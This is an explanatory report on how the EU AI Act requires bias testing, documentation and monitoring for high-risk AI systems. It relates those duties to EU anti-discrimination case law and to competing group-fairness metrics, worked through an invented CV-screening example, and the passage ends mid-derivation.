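# Evidence of fairness for high-risk AI under the EU AI Act: bias testing before launch and monitoring afterwards

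## What the AI Act requires and when it applies

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It bans nine practices, including social scoring, and places its heaviest demands on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores people for loans or marks exams. These demands address bias, among other dangers. Bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats different groups of people, or in how well it works for them. Companies that sell high-risk systems will have to look for bias in their data, test the system before launch, document the results and keep monitoring the system once customers use it. Authorities will have these records when they assess whether a system is fair.

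The Act's duties relevant to fairness are in half a dozen provisions, most of which deal with safety and quality in general. The Act has no article specifically on fairness and sets no numerical fairness threshold that a system must meet.

### High-risk systems and the people who answer for them

The European Commission's *Article 6*, a page in the official online edition of the Act, sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first applies if the system is a product such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and existing product law requires an outside body to assess that product before sale. The second is through Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential public and private services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Questions of fairness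 arise mostly under this list. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. Annex III covers only particular uses, so many AI systems in the same sectors fall outside it, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out. For example, a program that books interview rooms is not high-risk just because a personnel department runs it.

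Most duties under the AI Act fall on providers and deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole Act, reproduces the definitions of both. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes.

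In an invented example, a software company develops a tool that reads CVs and selects applicants for interview, tests it on 600 men and 400 women, and sells it to employers. The company is the provider and each employer is a deployer. An employer that builds the tool for its own use is both. The provider has nearly all the duties to produce evidence. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and, where they control the input data, make sure those data suit the system's purpose. Some deployers must also write a fundamental rights impact assessment. The Commission published a draft template for this assessment in November 2026 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

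Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use. An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants may therefore have to produce the provider's full set of evidence itself. The original developer must then help with documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers were not to turn its system into a high-risk one. If the developer did specify this, the employer has to test for bias with no right under Article 25 to the developer's help.

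### A product-safety law

The Act takes the same approach as the EU rules for toys, lifts and medical devices. Under those rules, the legislator sets general requirements and standards bodies supply the technical detail. The manufacturer checks its own product, compiles a file, signs a declaration and affixes the CE mark, which indicates that the product meets EU requirements. In most cases, no authority has to approve the product before sale. National market surveillance authorities can later demand the file, examine the product, and order the company to correct or withdraw it. A provider of a high-risk AI system that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

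The approach suits hazards that a laboratory can measure once for every buyer. Discrimination is harder to assess this way, because the effect of a CV tool depends on who applies, what the job is and what the employer does with the result. Providers write the file for authorities, and the Act gives a rejected applicant no right to see it.

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, will usually supervise a provider that builds a hiring tool on its own general-purpose AI model. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has had exclusive competence over most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model.

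### What the provider must do before launch

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to run a continuous risk management process over the whole life of the system. The provider must identify and evaluate the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, take measures against them, and repeat the analysis when data from actual use come in. Discrimination counts as a risk to fundamental rights. The process covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Some risk may remain if it "is judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who decides this. For most systems it will be the provider, though an authority may later disagree.

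Article 9(8) will govern most of the statistical evidence. It requires providers to test before launch against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. A metric is a number calculated from the test results, such as the gap between the shares of men and women whom the CV tool selects. A threshold is the value at which the system fails. Because the provider must fix both beforehand, it cannot compute ten metrics and then rely on the one with the best result. The provider chooses the metric and threshold, however, and the Act does not explain "probabilistic". The intended purpose, against which their suitability is judged, also comes from the provider's own instructions, sales material and documentation.

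The European Commission's *Article 10* covers the data a system learns from (training data), the data developers use to tune it (validation data) and the data they hold back for an independent check before launch (testing data). Article 10(2)(f) requires an examination of all three for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law", especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. For example, a CV-screening tool that passes over women will leave the employer with few records of successful women, and the next version may learn from those records. Point (g) requires "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" the biases identified under point (f).

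Article 10(3) adds that the data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative", and that the provider must keep errors and gaps out of them "to the best extent possible". The data must also have appropriate statistical properties for the groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. The European Commission's plain-language summary above the article omits both qualifiers, which makes the duty look stricter than it is. A provider may meet the standard with a combination of data sets, so a single unbalanced data set is not in itself a breach. If a system involves no training, as with hand-written rules, these duties apply only to the testing data.

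Article 10 covers the data used to develop a system, while Article 9 requires tests of how the finished system performs. A report on the data cannot replace those tests, because a provider can balance its training data perfectly between men and women and still end up with a tool that selects fewer women, for example because it penalises career breaks.

All of this has to end up on paper. Article 11 obliges the provider to draw up technical documentation before launch and keep it up to date, and Annex IV lists the contents. For fairness the most important items are these:

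- the testing procedures, with the main characteristics of the test data;
- the metrics for accuracy, robustness and compliance with the other requirements, and for potentially discriminatory impacts;
- the test logs, and test reports that the responsible persons have dated and signed;
- the degree of accuracy for specific persons or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used;
- the foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk, including discrimination.

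Annex IV goes further than Article 9 because a provider cannot fill in the second item without some measure of discriminatory impact, while Article 9 does not explicitly ask for a comparison between groups. The signatures also matter because they link a named person to a result on a given date. Small and mid-sized companies may supply the Annex IV elements in simplified form, on a template that the Commission has to create. How much detail on bias remains will depend on that template.

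The provider must pass some of this information on to the customer. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must describe the system's capabilities and limits, including, "when appropriate", its performance for specific persons or groups. An employer that buys the CV tool might learn from them that it works less well for applicants over fifty. The phrase "when appropriate" leaves room for argument about when a provider may withhold these figures.

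Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must declare the level and the metrics in the instructions. If the CV tool is tested on 600 men and 400 women, the men's results make up 60% of the overall accuracy figure, so a strong result for men can hide a weak one for women. The group figures under Article 13 and Annex IV show this difference. For systems that continue learning after launch, Article 15 also requires a design that reduces the risk of biased outputs feeding back into future inputs.

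### Who checks the evidence

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for demonstrating that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, providers in seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including hiring and credit, carry out this assessment themselves through what the Act calls internal control. Nobody outside the company has to review the bias test before the system is sold. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs the EU declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and, in most cases, registers the system in an EU database.

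Biometric systems are the exception within Annex III. The category covers remote identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, the sorting of people by sensitive traits, and emotion recognition. Their providers may use internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, that cover the requirements. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority to carry out such assessments. It examines the file and can ask for more tests or run its own. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, only the standard on quality management had appeared when the briefing was updated in October 2026. Until the missing standards appear, biometric providers must use a notified body. If the system is intended for a police, immigration or asylum authority,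 the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure for the product, with the AI requirements as part of it.

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 72 also requires post-market monitoring, a second stage of evidence in which the provider collects and analyses data on how the system performs after launch.

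### Declaring a listed system not high-risk

A provider of a system listed in Annex III can avoid all these duties if the system poses no significant risk of harm. Article 6(3) allows this where the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a human has completed, detects patterns or deviations in earlier decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, or carries out a preparatory task. A program that converts CVs into a uniform layout would plausibly qualify.

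A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the exemption in Article 6(3) does not apply to it. The Act uses the definition of profiling in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as performance at work. The CV-screening tool profiles applicants when it predicts who will do well in a job, so its provider cannot use the exemption.

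A provider can use the exemption without prior approval, but it must document its reasoning, register the system, and give authorities the assessment on request. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, also removed the field for a short summary of the provider's grounds from the registration form. The public can still see that a company relies on the exemption and which of the four conditions it cites, but can no longer see its reasons. An authority that disagrees with the assessment can order the provider to bring the system into compliance, and can fine a provider that misclassified the system to escape the rules.

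### The Digital Omnibus and the new dates

The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main rules for Annex III systems would have started to apply. It delayed the rules by sixteen months for Annex III systems and by twelve months for AI in regulated products. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council explain that standards, guidance and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were all late.

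| Date | What applies or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application of the Act |
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance and template for post-market monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

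The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain the classification rules, the requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. The provisions on conformity assessment and post-market monitoring are outside those sections and formally began to apply in August 2026. But they concern high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a system high-risk does not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* accordingly gives December 2027 as the start date for Annex III, without separating the postponed provisions from the others.

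Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system that reaches the market before its start date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Once a provider has lawfully sold a single copy, it may go on selling the same type and model. A company that launches its CV tool in November 2027 could therefore supply private employers for years without producing the evidence described above, though discrimination law would still bind those employers. The Omnibus does not define a significant change, so a vendor that retrains its model every few months will soon have to consider whether retraining counts as one.

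The text on bias changed little. Article 10(5) had let providers of high-risk systems process special category data (the data the GDPR protects most strictly, such as ethnic origin and health) to find and correct bias. The legislators replaced it with a new Article 4a, which extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems. Article 4a already applies, unlike the high-risk requirements, so providers can start testing now. Articles 9, 13 and 15 and Annex IV kept their 2024 wording.

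### The Commission's guidelines

Article 6(5) of the Act required the Commission to explain, by 2 February 2026, how to classify systems. The Commission missed that deadline and published a draft on 19 May, after "various delays" (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). The consultation closed on 23 July. The final text was planned for the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), and does not seem to have appeared by the autumn.

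The draft interprets the exemption in Article 6(3) strictly, and Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft also gives guidance on the role of human oversight. The CV-screening tool is high-risk under the Act itself, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if a recruiter makes the final choice. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that the draft is not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities will probably follow the guidelines anyway.

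Article 96 also requires guidelines on the duties of deployers and on how to apply Articles 8 to 15, which contain the duties on testing, data and documentation. These guidelines matter more for evidence of fairness than the classification draft, which runs to 167 pages but, as Hogan Lovells note, deals only with whether a system is high-risk. The Commission has said that the guidelines on requirements will come later. Article 96 sets no deadline for them, and the Omnibus recitals state only that such support should be in place "in due time". A provider designing its bias tests now, for a launch after 2 December 2027, has to work from the wording of the articles alone.

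## Bias, unfairness and unlawful discrimination

The articles on data and testing do not define bias. Article 10 refers to biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, but does not explain how the technical term relates to the legal one. A provider can measure bias itself, but only a court can rule that someone has suffered unlawful discrimination, and it will look at a particular decision or practice, the reasons for it and the alternatives. Fairness is a moral judgement, and people may disagree about it even when they accept the same figures and the same law.

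### What the terms mean

Engineers generally use "bias" for a pattern they can measure. The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 24027 defines it as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups". *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024) cites this definition in its guidance for equality bodies, the national institutions that promote equal treatment and assist victims of discrimination. Statisticians use the word more narrowly, for estimates that are on average too high or too low. A program that predicts lower salaries for women than they will earn is biased in both senses. If women will earn less than men and the program predicts this correctly, it has no statistical bias, but its output still differs systematically between men and women.

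Neither definition implies wrongdoing. A CV tool for a nursing post, for example, should favour nurses. But Mittelstadt notes that the Act uses "bias" in a critical sense, and the Commission's 2021 impact assessment defined bias as errors that "create unfair outcomes". The neutral definition suits testing better because a tester can establish that a difference exists before anyone has decided whether it is acceptable.

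Fairness concerns whether the treatment is right. The ISO report describes a fair outcome as one that respects established facts, beliefs and norms and does not result from "favouritism or unjust discrimination". This description is nearly circular, since the reader must already know what is unjust. One employer may think it fair to apply the same rule to every applicant, while another may think it fair to allow for years spent caring for children. A system can also be unfair without any bias between groups. A tool that discards a tenth of CVs at random treats men and women alike, but it rejects good applicants for no reason.

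EU directives distinguish two forms of unlawful discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, such as sex, ethnic origin, disability, age or religion. A CV tool that deducts points from women discriminates directly. Employers can justify direct discrimination only in cases that the legislation specifically allows. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral rule or practice puts people with a protected characteristic at a "particular disadvantage" without objective justification. For example, a CV tool that deducts points for part-time work may discriminate indirectly, because more women than men work part-time.

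Meding (2025) points out in *It's complicated. The relationship of algorithmic fairness and non-discrimination regulations* that direct discrimination under EU law requires no intent, and Mittelstadt makes the same point about indirect discrimination. Mittelstadt expects most cases involving AI to be indirect, because developers often remove protected characteristics from the data. The system may then rely on a proxy, a neutral variable that correlates with a protected characteristic, as a postcode can with ethnic origin.

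The directives cover only certain characteristics in certain areas of life. The EU directive on age discrimination applies to work but not to loans, so a credit-scoring system that disadvantages older people may comply with it, though national law may be stricter. The directive on ethnic origin excludes differences of treatment based on nationality. The student paper *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026) describes how the Dutch tax authority's software gave higher fraud-risk scores to foreign nationals who claimed childcare benefits. A claimant relying on the ethnic origin directive in that case would have to argue that nationality stood in for ethnic origin.

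### A lawful difference and a hidden one

In *Cadman* (Court of Justice, Case C-17/05, 2006), a British health and safety inspector earned less than male colleagues in the same grade who had served longer. Women there had shorter service on average, so pay by seniority put them at a disadvantage. The Court held that an employer may generally reward length of service, since experience usually helps people do their jobs better. The employer has to justify the practice in detail only if the worker provides evidence that raises serious doubts about whether longer service improves performance in the job. A bias metric would have detected the pay gap but could not have determined whether it was lawful.

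A metric can also show no difference when there is discrimination in law. Suppose the CV tool selects 150 of the 600 men and 100 of the 400 women for interview. Both rates are 25%, so comparing them shows no gap. But suppose 80 of the women mention maternity leave in their CVs, and the tool marks them down for it and selects only 4 of them, or 5%. It selects 96 of the other 320 women, or 30%, which brings the overall rate for women up to 25%. At the 30% rate, 24 of the 80 would have been selected, so about 20 women missed an interview because of the penalty.

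Under EU law, treating a woman less favourably because of pregnancy or maternity leave is sex discrimination. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice held that a woman refused a job because she is pregnant does not need to point to a man who was more successful. An employer therefore cannot defeat her claim by showing that average results for men and women are equal.

Mittelstadt warns that comparing groups on one characteristic at a time, such as race or sex, can hide a disadvantage that affects only Black women. Meding considers it an open question how far the EU Court of Justice recognises such intersectional discrimination. In *Parris* (2016), the Court refused to find discrimination on a combination of two grounds when neither was sufficient alone.

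### How a claimant proves discrimination

Rejected applicants seldom have direct proof of discrimination, because the employer holds the records. The directives therefore divide the burden of proof. The claimant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, which lawyers call a prima facie case. The burden then shifts to the respondent to prove that there was no breach of equal treatment. A respondent who cannot prove this loses, even if nobody knows exactly how the decision was made.

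For indirect discrimination, the claimant has to identify a rule or practice and show that it disadvantages a protected group compared with others in a similar situation. With the CV tool, this could be the practice of interviewing only applicants above a certain score, together with figures showing that fewer women reach it. The employer can dispute the figures. It can also accept them and offer an objective justification, which has three parts:

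- **A legitimate aim.** Finding capable staff would qualify.
- **Appropriate means.** The score has to serve that aim, so the employer needs evidence that high scorers do the job better.
- **Necessity.** The employer must not have an equally effective method that disadvantages women less, such as the same tool without a penalty for career breaks.

The employer, as deployer, will normally be the respondent in such a case, but the provider holds most of the evidence about how the tool works. The applicant has even less evidence than the employer. Deman identifies three obstacles: even experts may be unable to explain a complex system's output, companies keep source code and data confidential, and analysing them costs more than most individuals can afford. Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, but Deman doubts that it extends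 to detailed technical documents. Shrishak and Pénicaud (2025), in *European policy guidelines on AI and algorithm-driven discrimination*, cite a similar problem in the public sector, where there is a lack of meaningful information about how authorities use AI.

### Statistics in *Seymour-Smith*

The leading case on statistical evidence concerned unfair dismissal. According to a Court of Justice press release (1999), Nicole Seymour-Smith and Laura Perez started work for their British employers in February 1990 and lost their jobs in May 1991. British law protected employees against unfair dismissal only after two years of service. Seymour-Smith and Perez argued that this rule indirectly discriminated against women, because fewer women than men stayed in a job that long.

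In 1985, when the government introduced the two-year requirement, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met it. The Court held that the best approach was to compare these two proportions. Counting the women affected would not be enough, because that number also depends on how many women work. According to the judgment's text on the legal database Lexploria, the test was whether a "considerably smaller percentage of women than men" could fulfil the requirement. The Court thought the 1985 figures did not, on the face of it, show this, but added that a smaller gap could be enough if it was persistent and relatively constant over a long period. National courts also had to check that the figures covered enough people and did not reflect chance or short-term effects.

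The gap of 8.5 percentage points looks small or large depending on which ratio is used. Women were 89% as likely as men to qualify for protection. The rule excluded 31.1% of women and 22.6% of men, so women were about 38% more likely to go without protection. The court did not prescribe either ratio in its judgment.

British judges disagreed about whether the same evidence showed a considerable difference. According to the House of Lords judgment on BAILII, a free case-law database, the Divisional Court found that it did not, and the Court of Appeal then found that it did. After the Court of Justice answered its questions, the House of Lords ruled by three to two that the difference was considerable, largely because it had persisted. The women still lost, because the government had justified the rule as a way to encourage employers to recruit. A single pre-launch test of a CV tool, however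 large, could not show whether a difference persists.

### Why there is no fixed threshold

The Court of Justice interprets EU law, and national courts apply it to the facts. Whether a gap is large enough is usually a question of fact for the national courts. Thompsons' *European Court of Justice Decision in Seymour-Smith*, a law firm's note on the ruling, complained that the Court had provided very little guidance on this question. The wording has also varied from case to case. Mittelstadt lists "considerably more", "far more" and "almost exclusively women", and considers it difficult if not impossible to turn such phrases into numbers.

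The newer directives make a single numerical threshold even less likely because they refer to a "particular disadvantage", which a claimant can establish without statistics. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had placed meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, out of residents' reach. Meters elsewhere hung at about 1.7 metres, so it was clear without a percentage who was disadvantaged. The Court held that a particular disadvantage does not have to be a serious or obvious case of inequality.

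A threshold would not decide most cases, because the court must still consider whether the gap is justified. A large gap may be lawful if the job requires a skill that fewer women have and the employer tests it accurately, while a smaller gap may be unlawful if it results from a criterion unrelated to the work. The provider's test cannot establish in advance whether a gap will be lawful for every employer that buys the tool.

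### Opaque systems and refused information

The Court has made it easier for claimants to raise a presumption of discrimination when they cannot see how a decision was made. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer gave workers in the same grade individual pay supplements. ICLR's *Handels-og Kontorfunktionærernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening* (1991) describes the criteria as known only to the employer. Figures for 157 workers showed that men earned 6.85% more on average, but the women could not tell which criterion was responsible. The Court held that when a pay system totally lacks transparency, and women show that their average pay is lower than men's across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate.

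This reasoning fits software well. An employer that cannot explain a ranking is in much the same position as Danfoss, and it would not meet its burden of proof by saying that the model decided. But the women in *Danfoss* also had pay figures, while a rejected applicant rarely knows who else applied or whom the tool selected.

In *Meister* (2012), a Russian-born engineer applied twice to a German company for essentially the same software job. The company rejected her both times without an interview or reasons. She wanted to know whether it had hired someone else and on what basis. The Court held that EU discrimination law gave her no right to this information. However, when deciding whether to presume discrimination, a court could consider the company's complete refusal to disclose anything, the match between her qualifications and the advertisement, and the fact that she had not received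 an interview.

An employer's silence is thus one piece of evidence among several, and the employer may decide that disclosure would harm it more than silence would. In *Schuch-Ghannadan* (2019), the Court also allowed claimants to rely on general labour-market statistics if they cannot reasonably obtain figures for the workers concerned. Such statistics may support a claim about part-time work, but they are less useful for challenging a CV tool, whose effects depend on how its provider built it.

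### Does compliance show that a system does not discriminate?

Providers and their customers may be tempted to treat compliance with the Act as an answer to a discrimination claim. Set out in full, the argument would run as follows:

1. The provider examined its data, took measures against the biases it found and tested the system, as the Act requires.
2. This work revealed every way in which the system disadvantages a protected group.
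3. The measures removed those disadvantages.
4. The system behaves the same way for customers as it did in the tests.
5. A system without such disadvantages does not discriminate in law.
6. Therefore the system does not discriminate.

Most providers of Annex III systems assess themselves, so the claim that a provider did the required work will often rest on its own word. The provider also defines the intended purpose and the expected accuracy for each group. Mittelstadt describes a skin-cancer detector that works badly on darker skin. Its provider could present it as a product for lighter-skinned patients, or declare a low expected accuracy for darker-skinned patients, and the system would then appear to work as intended. An authority could challenge such a description. The analysis that follows assumes that the provider has done everything properly.

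It is much less plausible that the work reveals every disadvantage. Deman, following Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, traces some bias to the choice of what a system predicts. If a developer defines a good employee as one who stays for years, the tool will disadvantage groups that have historically left jobs sooner. The records may be accurate and representative, so examining the data alone could easily miss the problem. Testing the finished tool might catch it, but only for the groups the provider chose to compare. In the maternity example, a test that compares only men with women finds no disadvantage.

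The Act does not require the provider to remove every disadvantage it finds. Article 10 requires "appropriate measures", and Article 9 allows some risk to remain if it is acceptable. If the provider corrects a disadvantage by adding points to every woman's score until selection rates are equal, the tool treats some men less favourably because of their sex. EU law permits positive action, but in *Kalanke* (1995) the Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically gave priority to equally qualified women in jobs where women were under-represented.

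The results also depend on how customers use the system. An employer may interview the top 5% of applicants when the provider tested the top 25%, or advertise a job that attracts a different mix of people than in the test.

Even perfect bias tests cannot establish whether a system discriminates unlawfully. Deman concludes that a system can comply fully with the Act and still produce discriminatory outcomes, because none of the Act's provisions establishes whether an outcome is discriminatory. She argues from the structure of the Act, as no court has yet applied the high-risk requirements, but the legal tests above support her. An individual can claim direct discrimination whatever the averages are. In a claim of indirect discrimination, justification depends on the employer's aim and alternatives, which the provider has not assessed. Recital 45 also confirms that the Act leaves existing discrimination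 law unaffected.

The provider's records are still useful in court. An employer could use a careful comparison of men and women to rebut a presumption of sex discrimination, though it would help little against a claim about disability. Claimants can use the same records if they obtain them, and Mittelstadt expects test results to help equality bodies establish a prima facie case.

### Does Article 10 require fair outputs?

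Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about how far the Act's rules on bias extend beyond data to outputs. Meding takes the narrowest view. Article 10(2)(f) requires an examination of training, validation and testing data for bias, and he classes all three as inputs. Point (g) requires measures against the biases identified under point (f), so he reads it as limited to data too, although its language resembles that of research on measuring outputs. He finds a rule on biased outputs only in Article 15(4), which covers systems that continue to learn after launch and so would not cover a CV tool that its provider freezes before sale. Meding concludes that the Act otherwise leaves discriminatory outputs entirely to general discrimination law.

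Deman largely agrees. She reads Article 10 as governing bias at the input level and thinks it cannot solve the proxy problem, because a system can reconstruct a protected characteristic from other variables however clean the data are. Mittelstadt instead emphasises measurements of the finished system, including gaps in performance between groups. In his handbook, he tells equality bodies to expect these measurements and treats them as the most important part of the technical documentation. He does not claim that Article 10 guarantees equal results, and he warns that providers largely set the standards authorities will judge them by.

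The wording of Article 10 supports Meding's reading. But a provider has to identify biases likely to lead to discrimination, and his own analysis suggests that these can be hard to predict from a data set. If the training data contain ten times as many men as women, the tool may work less well for women, or the imbalance may make no difference. The provider will often have to run the system and compare the results. Testing the outputs is then a way to examine the data, even if Article 10 does not set a result that the outputs must achieve.

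Other provisions weaken the claim that outputs go unregulated:

- **Article 9** requires tests of the finished system. Meding accepts that the article indirectly requires providers to identify and analyse discrimination. He objects that it covers only known and reasonably foreseeable risks, and asks whether indirect discrimination is foreseeable. For a hiring tool that penalises career breaks, it plainly is.
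- **Article 15** requires an appropriate level of accuracy from every high-risk system, including one that no longer learns. Accuracy is a property of outputs, though a high overall figure does not show equal treatment. Even the paragraph on feedback loops is narrower than it looks, because it concerns biased outputs that become future inputs, and does not set a general standard of fairness for outputs.
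- **Annex IV** asks for metrics of discriminatory impact and accuracy figures for specific groups. Meding argues that this only records work required elsewhere and adds no new duty. That is a fair reading of an annex on documentation, but the figures have to come from the system's outputs.

Articles 9 and 10 also use different standards. Article 9 refers to risk, which the Act defines as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Article 10 refers only to biases that are "likely" to have certain effects. Meding notes that the English text leaves unclear whether "likely" applies to all of these effects or only to those on health and safety. He concludes, partly from the German version, that it applies to all. On that reading, severity counts under Article 9 but not under Article 10. A rare fault that completely shuts out a blind applicant would therefore be easier to address under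 Article 9.

On the best reading, Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for bias and take appropriate measures, while Article 9 and Annex IV add tests of the system's outputs. None of them requires equal outcomes. If the CV tool had balanced training data but selected 30% of men and 18% of women, the gap alone would not prove a breach of Article 10. The market surveillance authority could still ask under Article 9 why the provider considered the remaining risk acceptable, and a rejected woman could sue the employer without proving any breach of the Act.

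## Measures of group fairness and why they conflict

A provider can use test results to calculate several measures that computer scientists call fairness metrics. One is the gap between selection rates, such as 30% for men and 18% for women. Others compare how often the system makes mistakes about each group, or how far users can rely on its positive decisions for each group. A system can do well on one metric and badly on another, and for most real systems engineering cannot remove this conflict.

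*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) calls the Act's approach to fairness "notably ambiguous" because it leaves the choice of metric to the provider. That choice can decide whether a system passes. ISO/IEC's technical report *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), the source of the definition of bias above, covers four metrics by name and others in a further section.

### The CV-screening tool's results

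In its pre-launch test, the CV-screening tool processes CVs from 600 men and 400 women. Half of the men (300) and 40% of the women (160) are qualified for the job. These shares are called base rates. The calculations below assume that the "qualified" labels are correct, although they can be wrong. The tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in both groups.

| | Men | Women |
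|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 240 | 128 |
| Qualified and rejected | 60 | 32 |
| Unqualified and selected | 30 | 24 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 270 | 216 |
| Total | 600 | 400 |

The main metrics are all calculated from these eight counts, and each requires a particular rate to be the same for both groups. The results below assume that only exact equality passes, though in practice a provider would set a tolerance.

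| Metric | What must be equal | Men | Women | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate: selected ÷ all applicants | 270/600 = 45% | 152/400 = 38% | Fails |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate (TPR): qualified and selected ÷ all qualified | 240/300 = 80% | 128/160 = 80% | Passes |
| Equalised odds | TPR, and also the false positive rate (FPR): unqualified and selected ÷ all unqualified | 80%; 30/300 = 10% | 80%; 24/240 = 10% | Passes |
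| Predictive parity | Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV): qualified and selected ÷ all selected | 240/270 = 88.9% | 128/152 = 84.2% | Fails |
| Calibration | Share of qualified people at each score | 88.9% of selected, 18.2% of rejected | 84.2% of selected, 12.9% of rejected | Fails |

### What each metric protects

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, protects a group's access to interviews. The CV tool misses it by 7 percentage points, and the ratio of the two selection rates is 0.84. A provider can calculate selection rates without knowing who was qualified. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) therefore describes the metric as especially relevant to areas such as employment and credit, where reliable information about the correct outcome is hard to obtain. But demographic parity does not protect qualified individuals. A provider could satisfy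 it by selecting the best 45% of men and a random 45% of women, and many qualified women would lose interviews to unqualified women. It could also satisfy it by cutting the number of men selected from 270 to 228, which lowers their rate to 38% without selecting any more women.

Equal opportunity protects qualified applicants from being overlooked more often because of their group. It does not cover unqualified applicants, so a tool that selected 10% of unqualified men and no unqualified women would still pass. It also does not help a woman who is unqualified because earlier employers refused to train her.

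Equalised odds also compares false positive rates. A false positive in hiring gives an unqualified person an interview, but in fraud detection it makes an innocent person a suspect, so a gap in false positive rates may be the most serious inequality there. A system can satisfy equalised odds and still give one group fewer interviews, as the CV tool does. A provider can also equalise the rates by making the tool worse for the group it served better, which benefits nobody.

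Predictive parity means that a positive decision is equally reliable for each group. The men the CV tool selects are slightly more likely to be qualified than the women it selects, and recruiters who notice this may start to discount its recommendations of women. The metric leaves out everyone the tool rejects. If the tool selected only nine women, eight of them qualified, its precision for women would be 88.9%, the same as for men, even though it would have rejected 95% of the qualified women.

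Calibration applies the same idea to scores. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls a score well calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to have the predicted outcome, whatever their group. For a hiring score *s*, the condition is:

P(qualified | score = *s*, man) = P(qualified | score = *s*, woman), for every *s*

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) also requires each score to match the share of people with that score who are qualified, so that 70% of the men and 70% of the women who score 0.7 are qualified. The CV tool only selects or rejects applicants, and among both the selected and the rejected, the share who are qualified is not quite the same for women as for men.

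A calibrated score can still exclude a whole group. Since 40% of the women are qualified, a provider could give every woman a score of 0.4, which would be perfectly calibrated for women. An employer that interviewed only applicants above 0.5 would then interview no women. Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity either. If most men above the cut-off score 0.9 and most women above it score 0.6, a larger share of the selected men will be qualified, even though the scores are calibrated for both groups.

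### Why equal precision and equal error rates conflict

The CV tool treats qualified men and women alike, and unqualified men and women alike, yet its precision differs. The cause is the difference in base rates. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified. The tool selects a fraction *p* × TPR of the group who are qualified and a fraction (1 − *p*) × FPR who are not. Precision is the first fraction divided by the sum of both:

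PPV = *p* × TPR / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR)

The ratio of unqualified to qualified people among those selected is therefore:

(1 − PPV) / PPV = (1 − *p*) × FPR / (*p* × TPR)

Solving for the false positive rate gives:

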